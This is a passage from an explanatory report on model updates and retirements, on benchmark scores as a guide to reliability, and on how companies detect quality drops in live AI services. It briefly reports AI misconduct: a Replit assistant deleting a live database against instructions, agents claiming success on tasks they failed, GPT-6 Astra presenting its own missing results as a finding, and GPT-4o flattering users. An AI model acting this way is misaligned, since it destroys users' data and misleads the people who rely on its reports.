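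A month later, OpenAI retired the three versions of GPT-5.1 as well. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations continue on newer models, and so do custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. Someone who had spent weeks adjusting those instructions to suit GPT-4o would find their custom GPT running on a different model and be unable to switch back.

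### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Unlike the infrastructure faults of 2025, none of them involved the inference software, and developers who used the same models through the API noticed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives this history:

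| Change | In force (2026) | Purpose | How it passed testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort setting | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Tests found slightly weaker results and much less delay on most tasks |
| Removal of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper restart of idle sessions | A bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour |
| Word limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter answers | The evaluations that Anthropic ran found no regression |

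Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the app seemed to have frozen. A notice in the app explained the change, and users could set the level back, but most kept the new default. In April, after many complaints, Anthropic restored the high setting and set the default for the newer Opus 4.7 one step above high.

Anthropic wrote in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is accurate if "models" means the weights. But Anthropic knew from its own tests that medium effort gave slightly weaker results, and it accepted this in exchange for speed, so Claude got worse for programmers who never opened the settings.

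The removal of earlier reasoning was a bug. The software normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made earlier edits. If a session sits idle long enough, the service deletes its cache to make room, and the model must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. To reduce that processing, Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the code removed it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block.

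From then on, Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Because of the missing text, the stored cache also no longer matched the conversation, so the service had to process more of the conversation from scratch each time. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected, so the people who got the worst answers may also have used up their limits fastest.

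The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests of single components, end-to-end tests of the entire program, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, hid the symptoms. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, the company ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6.

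Anthropic introduced the word limit with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The instruction capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regression. During the investigation, its engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect. One of those evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit. A likely reason is that a coding model plans and checks its work in the text between steps, so shortening that text also cuts some of the thinking.

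Because the changes started on different dates and affected different users, the complaints looked like general dissatisfaction, much as they had in 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 of her session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading code before editing it to editing it right away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every detail of the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes the company found.

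One commenter quoted by InfoQ complained that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. The objection is fair because a benchmark score applies only to the combination of weights, prompt and effort setting that was tested, and in six weeks Anthropic had changed both the prompt and the effort setting without updating the published scores.

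Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more of its staff use exactly the version customers get, and more gradually release changes that might affect quality.

### Snapshots, and what happens when they expire

Developers who use the API have some protection against such changes. They can request a dated snapshot of a model, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, whose weights stay the same, and they write the system prompt and choose the settings themselves. When a new version comes out, they can test it and switch once it handles their important tasks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends this and advises developers to rerun their tests after even minor updates, because regressions otherwise tend to go unnoticed until users complain.

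A company can still change the inference software that runs a snapshot, and it eventually retires the snapshot itself. Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, about a year after the date in that snapshot's name. Requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before a retirement. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models and three months for specialized variants of them, according to its *Deprecations* page.

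Even so, a developer complained on the OpenAI community forum on October 30, 2026 that OpenAI would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027 "without required notice". The shutdown was 76 days away, though OpenAI may have announced it before the post.

Models are retired often because new ones keep being released. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists the release of GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, 2026, and of its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, seven weeks later, on November 17. *Deprecation notice* reproduces an email to developers about another round of shutdowns that year, in which OpenAI said the shutdowns were meant to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

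In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved software off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. He found 5,139 changes that matched an official retirement. Two people checked a sample of 300 by hand, and Kim used their labels to correct the totals. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days late.

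| Retired model or service | Notice | Moves made after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 days | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

Longer notice was associated with earlier moves, and in Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cut the odds of a late move by about 60%. But the two OpenAI previews had very different results despite almost identical notice, and the evidence for a full year's notice comes from one service, the Assistants API. Leaving that service meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may itself have made people plan ahead.

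A late move doesn't always mean a broken product. The checkers classed 40% of the late moves they confirmed as repairs of software in use and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure. Many public GitHub projects are hobby projects that nobody maintains closely, so large companies probably do better.

The worst failures are silent, and they made up about 8% of the confirmed moves. An app that receives an error from a retired model can hide it from its users. In one project, a feature that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" for every photo. In a few cases, the developer caused the failure by pinning a model snapshot to keep the software stable and then forgetting about it.

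### Why subscribers usually can't keep a version

Users of the consumer app can't select a snapshot. A subscriber may be able to choose a model by name, but the weights behind that name can change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, so someone who had chosen GPT-4o in April 2025 still got the flattering version. The company can also change the app's system prompt, default effort and router without changing the model's name.

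Subscribers also get less notice. ChatGPT's users learned of GPT-4o's removal 15 days in advance, while developers could continue to use it through the API. Administrators at large customers can switch on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, but its instructions list GPT-4o as both retired and available.

Companies have sensible reasons for not offering more. Every version in service needs its own copies of the weights in chip memory, and a model with few users runs on few machines, so its users wait longer. Each version also needs its own prompt, tools and safety filters, which engineers have to maintain and test. When a fault turns up, the company wants to repair it for everyone at once, but a subscriber who had pinned the version in service on April 26, 2025 might have kept the flattery.

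Pinning also has a drawback for the user. In the example of 1,000 questions, someone who stays on the old version avoids 60 new mistakes but gives up 100 improvements. Most people would be better off updating. Staying can make sense for someone whose work depends on a few tasks that already go well, and that person is also the most likely to pay for the service. A fixed transition period would let subscribers compare both versions on their own tasks without obliging the company to keep old models indefinitely. OpenAI offered Plus users roughly that with GPT-4o, but only after they had protested.

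## Why a high benchmark score does not show that a model is reliable

An update can raise a model's score and still break answers that people relied on, because the score records only the net change. Scores are a weak guide to reliability even when nobody updates anything. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A score is an average over many tasks.
2. Testers usually try each task only once or a few times.
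3. The tasks differ from the ones that users bring.
4. Testers reach the model through different software and settings from those that users get.
5. Therefore, a score does not fix the failure rate that a user meets.

Two services with the same benchmark score can fail the same person at very different rates. A better score may still usually mean a better model.

### What an average leaves open

Suppose model A solves every task 80% of the time, while model B solves half of the tasks every time and the other half 60% of the time. Both score 80%, since 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. If a user needs the same task done correctly eight times, model A succeeds all eight times on 17% of tasks (0.8^8), and model B does so on 51% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^8). A third model, C, solves four-fifths of the tasks every time and never solves the others, and it also scores 80%.

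| Model | Score | Tasks solved all eight times | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every task, 80% of the time | 80% | 17% | Nearly 100% |
| B: half always, half 60% of the time | 80% | 51% | Nearly 100% |
| C: four-fifths always, the rest never | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a model scores *s* on a benchmark and makes *k* independent attempts at each task, the share of tasks it solves every time can be as low as *s*^*k*, if it fails all tasks equally often, or as high as *s*, if it always fails the same tasks. A model that scores 80% could therefore solve anywhere from 17% to 80% of tasks on all eight of eight attempts.

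Model C is the easiest to work with, because its users soon learn which jobs not to give it. Model A might fail at any job on any day, but it will solve almost anything within a few tries. That makes A the better choice for someone who can recognize a correct answer, such as a programmer with good automatic checks. The subscriber with the train ticket can't recognize the right refund deadline, which is why she had to ask.

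An average benchmark score gives every failure the same weight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Most benchmarks would score that failure zero, the same as a correct answer in the wrong format.

### How often a model succeeds every time

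The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent must follow company rules while serving simulated airline or shop customers. Programmers were already using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That suits code because tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but an airline can't make several refund decisions for a customer and then choose the best one.

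If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes ÷ number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*

If four out of five runs succeed, then four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. All ten sets contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%.

Some recent models still get many more tasks right at least once than they get right every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tested 13 agents on multi-stage analysis tasks, which included deciding whether to go ahead, divert or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got 26 of the 48 "go" tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only 15 right all three times. Its average over the three attempts must have been between 39% and 47%, and a reader could not work out either count from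 that average.

Consistency also depended on the kind of task. GPT-6 Astra got each "stop" task right either every time or never. GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the opposite. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents didn't get a single one right three times out of three, so repeating the test only confirmed that they couldn't do them.

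Real agents seem to fall somewhere between models A and C. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an agent running GPT-4o solved 22% of the hard tasks on one attempt and 9% on three out of three attempts. If the agent had been equally likely to solve every task, the second figure would have been about 1% (0.22^3), so its successes were concentrated on certain tasks. The model is old, but the calculation is useful to repeat on newer results. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a newer version of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, reports a similar measure, pass^3 divided by the ordinary score. A ratio of 1 means that the agent always solves the tasks it can solve.

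*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by the ordinary score and reliability by the share of tasks that succeed in every run. It compares two settings by counting the tasks that became consistently solved and the tasks that stopped being consistently solved. This way of counting flips is stricter because a task that goes from succeeding every time to succeeding most of the time counts as a loss.

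### Too few attempts to measure a failure rate

A tester can calculate pass^k only by running each task at least *k* times, and most run it fewer times than a user would care about. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which is typical of careful work this autumn, used three trials per task on the successor to τ-bench, two on VitaBench and only one on AutomationBench, where pass^k and pass@k therefore both equal the score.

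A perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence that a model does a task reliably. If the model succeeds in all *n* runs, the highest plausible failure rate, at the 95% confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |

Testers have a good reason for running each task only a few times. To estimate an average, they do better to spend money on more tasks than on more attempts at each, and running every task in a 500-task benchmark 300 times would take 150,000 runs. *VitaBench* (2025) did run each of its tasks 32 times, to find out how many runs give a stable average. But a user who depends on a model for three or four jobs needs to know how often it fails at those jobs.

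### Long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes a 50-step job 61% of the time (0.99^50). To complete 95% of such jobs, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

A score on short tasks is a poor predictor of success on long ones, because each extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose an agent completes 80% of ten-step tasks. If every step must be right and errors are independent, it gets about 97.8% of steps right, and its success rate on fifty-step tasks would be 0.8^5, or 33%.

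The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs four out of five, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes the 50-step job 90% of the time (0.998^50). Games offer some evidence that this happens. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an Epoch AI test in which models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game that involves a long series of decisions. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty, which would be nearly impossible if every mistake lost the game. At the hardest difficulty, where a player can presumably recover from fewer mistakes, it won 17%.

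Agents often don't notice their own mistakes, so they can't repair them. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes tests in which agents carry out office jobs across several business apps and pass only if the final state is fully correct. In one analysis of failed tasks, the agent had reported success in 72% of the failures for Anthropic's Opus, 91% for Google's Gemini and 84% for GPT-5.4. Zapier sells automation software and wrote the benchmark itself, and newer models may do better. An app can resend a request when a server returns an error, but if an agent updates 31 of 40 customer records and reports that it updated all of them, nobody has a reason to check.

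### Whether agents became more reliable as they became more capable

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from capability is the 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, including Kapoor and Narayanan, who criticized the 2023 GPT-4 study. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 12 metrics. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the airline part of τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files.

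| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar steps and similar cost on each run | Five runs of every task | Little |
| Robustness | Success despite tool errors, changed data formats or reworded requests | Random faults, altered formats and five rewordings of every task | Errors and formats were seldom a problem, while rewording still hurt some models |
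| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its confidence after each task | Better on average, mixed for individual tasks |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does | Another model judged the record of each run | Clearly fewer violations |

Their overall score averages the first three dimensions. They report safety separately because averaging could hide a rare disaster behind mostly good behavior. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistency is easier on τ-bench because an airline agent has a limited set of possible actions, while web search is open-ended.

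The rewording results followed the same pattern. Most of the leading models did nearly as well on reworded airline requests as on the originals, but several did much worse on reworded GAIA questions, probably because a slightly different reading of the question leads to a different search and then to a different answer. If a subscriber asks "Is it too late to cancel this?" instead of "Can I get a refund?", the wording is therefore less likely to change the answer when the ticket conditions are in the conversation than when the model has to find them.

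On predictability, models improved at estimating how often they succeed overall, and Claude models did this best. But on GAIA, models did not improve at telling which answers were wrong, and some recent ones got worse. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user choose which answers to check.

The consistency results are less clear than they look. The researchers measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are with

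outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

This gives 0.36 for model A, 0.52 for B and 1 for C. It also gives 1 to a model that fails every task every time, because predictable failure scores as high as predictable success. A model that improves from solving each task 10% of the time to solving it 50% of the time drops from 0.64 to 0. Some of the flat trend may therefore come from models that used to fail hard tasks consistently and now solve them occasionally. This may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers attribute that to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more. Users would generally prefer the model that solves the task half the time, unless they can't tell whether a given answer is correct.

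The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It used one agent setup per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety results. The τ-bench results rest on 26 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in 24 of the original 50. All the models scored higher on accuracy without the faulty tasks, so a flawed benchmark can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are now a generation behind. Still, these limits do not easily explain why the same models improved a great deal on some dimensions and barely at all on others.

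### Benchmark tasks and users' tasks

A user's failure rate depends on what she asks for:

failure rate a user meets = sum over kinds of task of (share of her requests × model's failure rate on that kind)

Suppose model X solves 95% of mathematics tasks and 70% of writing tasks, while model Y solves 75% and 90%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, both score 82.5%. For someone whose tasks are 80% writing and 20% mathematics, X succeeds 75% of the time and Y 87%.

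Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its Automation Reports, it also tests models on its own work, by the standards it applies to its employees. When it tested six models in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Hong also reports that no model met the employee standard on any task.

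*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the previous round, in October, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on the index (169 to 166), and the two tied on the work tasks at 65%. Over about a month, the index gap closed and a large gap opened on the work tasks.

The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace, and one attempt per task without help. Graders then counted how many of the required qualities each result had. With so few tasks, one can matter a lot. If all 11 count equally, a model that does 50 points better on one task raises its average by about 4.5 points. One lucky task could not explain a 17-point gap, but a second attempt at every task might well have narrowed or widened it.

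A score of 65% on this test doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A grader who checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report might have passed it.

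Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks differ from work. Benchmark designers often want to compare new models with older ones, which doesn't require comparing either with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And AI companies sometimes train their models for particular benchmarks. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgment, which are also the hardest to grade automatically.

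The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks in November, although Astra did badly at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be worth the most, such as chip design, biology and trading. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee finds the same kind of split within the Epoch index. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

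These tests include little that an ordinary subscriber would ask. Epoch AI's tasks are probably closer to office work than most benchmarks are, but they come from one small research organization, and its staff set the standard.

### The tested setup and the one people use

The same model can get very different scores depending on its harness, the set of tools it has for working on the tasks. The Arc Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. Fortune (2026) reported both figures in September, and noted that OpenAI had raised the result in its launch announcement from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live version. OpenAI called such adjustments normal. The lower score was still the best of any publicly available model, but the failure rate was 37%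 with the standard harness and almost zero with the more powerful one. Subscribers get whatever tools the app has, which may match neither harness.

An argument about election information in autumn 2026 concerned the same issue. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had a consulting firm, Dewey Square Group, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the findings for the US radio network NPR, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes them in detail.

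In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. 5.9% of answers contained a mistake that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The failure rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

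Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar. That comparison addresses the objection, but it was internal, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had also recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve how it handles requests for voting advice. Those instructions don't apply to the API, so a test through the API can't show whether the change worked.

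The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to good results. Most benchmark scores also come through the API, so if Claude's mistake about a deadline there is an unreliable guide to how the app performs, so is its high score on a mathematics test. Claude's poor result here also suggests that performance depends on the mix of tasks, since a Claude model led Epoch AI's work test a few weeks later, though the two tests may have used different versions.

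A separate test by NPR shows how much a chatbot's answer can depend on the conversation. Reporters posed as three New York voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and tried again, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative within two or three prompts. A benchmark that sent each question once would have recorded five refusals. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to draw out a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That may be true of the average voter, but some voters are in a hurry, and Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time."

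### The case for trusting the scores

The best argument for benchmark scores is that they have tracked the direction of progress. People who moved to a higher-scoring model every year now have a far more useful assistant, without anyone having measured pass^k. Better models make fewer mistakes, and a model that made none would be reliable by definition.

A very high score on the right tasks does guarantee a good deal of reliability, whatever the pattern of failures. If a model scores *s* on a benchmark, the share of the benchmark's tasks that it solves in all *k* attempts can't fall below *s*^*k*. This minimum rises quickly with the score. For eight attempts, it is 17% at a score of 80%, 72% at 96% and 92% at 99%.

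Evidence from outside benchmarks also suggests that accuracy has improved. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five leading models on common election questions. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that about half of the answers were inaccurate. In October 2026, the figure was 13.9%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the testers, questions and grading were different, and the 2024 group acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the developer interfaces it had used don't always answer like the chatbot websites. But the gap is large enough that accuracy very probably improved. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an internet search instead, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

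Models are also improving at paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept than earlier models did. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its work test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A fair complaint against such tests is that dropping solved tasks makes the average score understate the models' ability.

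The index and the work test also gave similar results where the differences between models were large. In October, the leading closed models handled Epoch AI's well-defined tasks best, while open-weight models, which generally score lower on benchmarks, struggled even with those. A wide gap in scores is decent evidence about which model will be more useful, but the models a paying subscriber chooses from are usually only two or three points apart, and a gap that small is poor evidence.

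There is much less evidence that reliability comes automatically with capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and that researchers replace benchmarks with harder ones as models catch up. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ as much as models A and C do.

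Users also raise the difficulty themselves. Someone who finds that an agent can manage a 50-step job will soon try it on one with 500 steps. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step completes about 61% of 50-step jobs. To complete the same share of 500-step jobs, it needs 99.9% accuracy, which means cutting its error rate per step to a tenth.

The remaining failures matter less when someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a coding assistant can be useful with a 10% failure rate because a programmer reviews its suggestions before they take effect, but that the same rate would be unacceptable in an agent that works unattended. The subscriber with the train ticket can reread the conditions before she relies on the answer. But if she asks an agent to claim the refund while she is at work, she will learn about a missed deadline only when the money doesn't arrive.

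## How degradation is found in a live service

If an agent misses a refund deadline, the subscriber finds out when the money doesn't arrive, but the company running the agent may never know, because its servers recorded a successful request.

An outage produces error codes, and Microsoft's automatic monitoring caught about three-quarters of the incidents on its platform before any customer reported them. When answer quality falls, the server still returns fluent text at the usual speed, with no error code. If an answer gives the wrong refund deadline, for example, a monitoring program can't detect the mistake unless it knows the right one. Good answers also vary so much between requests that a change since last week is little evidence of a fault. And a fault may affect only the requests that reach one group of servers.

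### How many tests it takes to see a drop

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an update has lowered a model's success rate, and tests each version on its own random set of tasks. The number of tasks depends partly on two choices. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a drop that is real. With those values,

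tasks per version = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the points on the normal curve that correspond to a 5% level and 80% power. For a drop from 80% to 79%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.326 ÷ 0.0001, or about 25,600 tasks per version. If an agent task costs $2 to run, testing both versions would cost about $100,000. A drop to 77% takes only about 2,900 tasks per version, because the number shrinks with the square of the difference.

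The engineer can do much better by giving both versions the same tasks. With separate sets, one version may simply draw more of the hard ones. With a shared set, only the tasks on which the versions disagree matter, and the formula becomes roughly

tasks = 7.85 × share of tasks on which the versions disagree ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Some of the disagreement is noise. In the *Exact on Paper* experiment, reordering the requests alone changed the grade on about 6% of the harder math problems. The last column of the table combines the real drop with that much assumed noise, split evenly between grades that improve and grades that worsen.

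| Success rate falls from 80% to | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 25,600 | 5,500 |
| 78% | 6,500 | 1,600 |
| 77% | 2,900 | 780 |
| 75% | 1,100 | 340 |

Using the same tasks saves less when a model's results vary more between runs. Model A from the earlier example, which fails any task 20% of the time, would pass one run and fail the other on 32% of tasks, so reusing them would save almost nothing.

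Faults that affect few requests are much harder to find. Suppose 1% of requests reach servers with a wrong setting, which cuts their success rate from 80% to 40%. The overall rate falls to 79.6%, and detecting that drop takes about 158,000 tasks per version. Testing only the faulty servers would take about 20 tasks, but nobody knows in advance which servers those are. Suppose the company instead tests each of 100 equal groups of servers, using a stricter threshold because 100 comparisons produce more false alarms. That takes about 47 tasks per group, or 4,700 in all. Splitting the results by server therefore takes far fewer tasks than measuring the overall rate, provided the fault is confined to particular servers. It won't help if the fault affects only sessions that have been idle for an hour.

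### The checks that a change goes through

A company normally starts with offline evaluation, running the new version on benchmark tasks before any customer uses it. This detects only problems that the tasks measure. For example, OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did not measure flattery. The test servers may also receive steady, artificial traffic, so a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes can go undetected.

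Next, the company's own staff use the new version. They notice things that no benchmark measures, such as an odd manner or an app that seems to freeze. But employees are not typical customers, and they often run a different version of the product. This seems to have been the case at both OpenAI and Anthropic. During its 2025 investigation of Codex, OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that customers had. After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version.

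Shadow traffic is a copy of live requests that the company sends to the new version while users see only the old version's replies. It tests the new version on real questions and real load without risk to users. Because users can't react to replies they don't see, the company has to grade them another way, usually with another model that makes its own mistakes. The user's next message also responds to the old version's reply, so the copied conversation soon stops making sense for the new one. Agents are harder to test this way, because a shadow copy that could use real tools might claim the subscriber's refund twice. The copied requests also use scarce chips. Anthropic didn't mention shadow traffic when it listed its usual checks in 2025.

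In a canary release, a small share of users are served by the new version, and engineers compare their error rates and delays with everyone else's before extending it. Crashes appear within minutes. Drops in quality take longer to detect, but a large service can detect them sooner than a small one because it has so many users. Suppose people give a thumbs-down to 0.5% of replies, and a fault raises that to 0.55%. By the formula above, detecting the change takes about 328,000 replies from each group. If the service sent 100 million replies a day, a canary with 1% of its traffic would collect that many in about eight hours.

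A canary release tests a change only under the conditions at the time. Anthropic's August 2025 routing error did limited harm for more than three weeks, until a different change made it much worse. Anthropic has promised soak periods, in which a change is held for a while before wider release, for changes that might lower Claude Code's quality. This gives slow-developing problems time to appear, but it also delays improvements.

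An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares how they behave, such as how they rate replies and whether they come back. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the test measures what people like, and the subscriber with the train ticket might well give a thumbs-up to a polite reply with the wrong deadline.

Tests that run at the same time can also interfere with each other. Engineers usually control them with feature flags, switches that turn a change on for some users and not for others. OpenAI removed more than 60 flags during the Codex investigation and was working on removing 80 more. Sixty on/off flags allow about a billion billion combinations, so engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

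After release, the company can run continuous evaluation on its production servers. A program sends tasks with known answers along the same route as customers' requests and grades the replies. This can catch faults in routing or hardware that no offline test would reach, and Anthropic promised to do it after the faults of 2025. Small drops take a long time to detect. Even with a well-established baseline, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% correct takes about 1,400 tasks, or 14 hours at 100 tasks an hour. The tasks also tend to be short, new conversations, unlike one that a user resumes after a break. And if the service sends follow-up requests to the same server, as Anthropic's did, the program may keep testing the same healthy machine.

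If any of these checks finds a problem, engineers can roll the service back to the previous version. A rollback is also a test. If complaints then stop, the change that engineers undid is the likely cause. When several changes overlap and engineers don't know which one to undo, they can restore the service quickly by undoing all of them, but they still won't be sure which one was at fault.

Checks can catch a bad change only if the change goes through them. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025, and the company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

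### Why engineers can't simply read the conversations

Reading users' conversations is the obvious way to find bad answers, but companies restrict who may read them because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets. Anthropic's restrictions on access slowed its search for the 2025 faults.

Companies can partly get around this by studying conversations in bulk. Anthropic Insights, for example, sorts conversations into clusters and gives researchers a description of each cluster and its size, but never the conversations themselves. Such a tool might show that twice as many people as last month are telling Claude it has forgotten something. But it can't give an engineer the exact input that made Claude forget, and a bug that depends on that input is very hard to fix without it.

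Conversations that users choose to send in help engineers find degradation. OpenAI improved the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation through the whole serving stack to the machine that ran it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. But these reports come mostly from people who noticed something wrong, so they will rarely include faults that produce plausible wrong answers.

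### What users' complaints are worth as evidence

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery, the Claude faults of 2025 and the Claude Code faults of 2026 before the companies understood them. The companies' own tests had missed all three. Anthropic says that in March 2026 neither its evaluations nor its staff could at first reproduce the problems users described.

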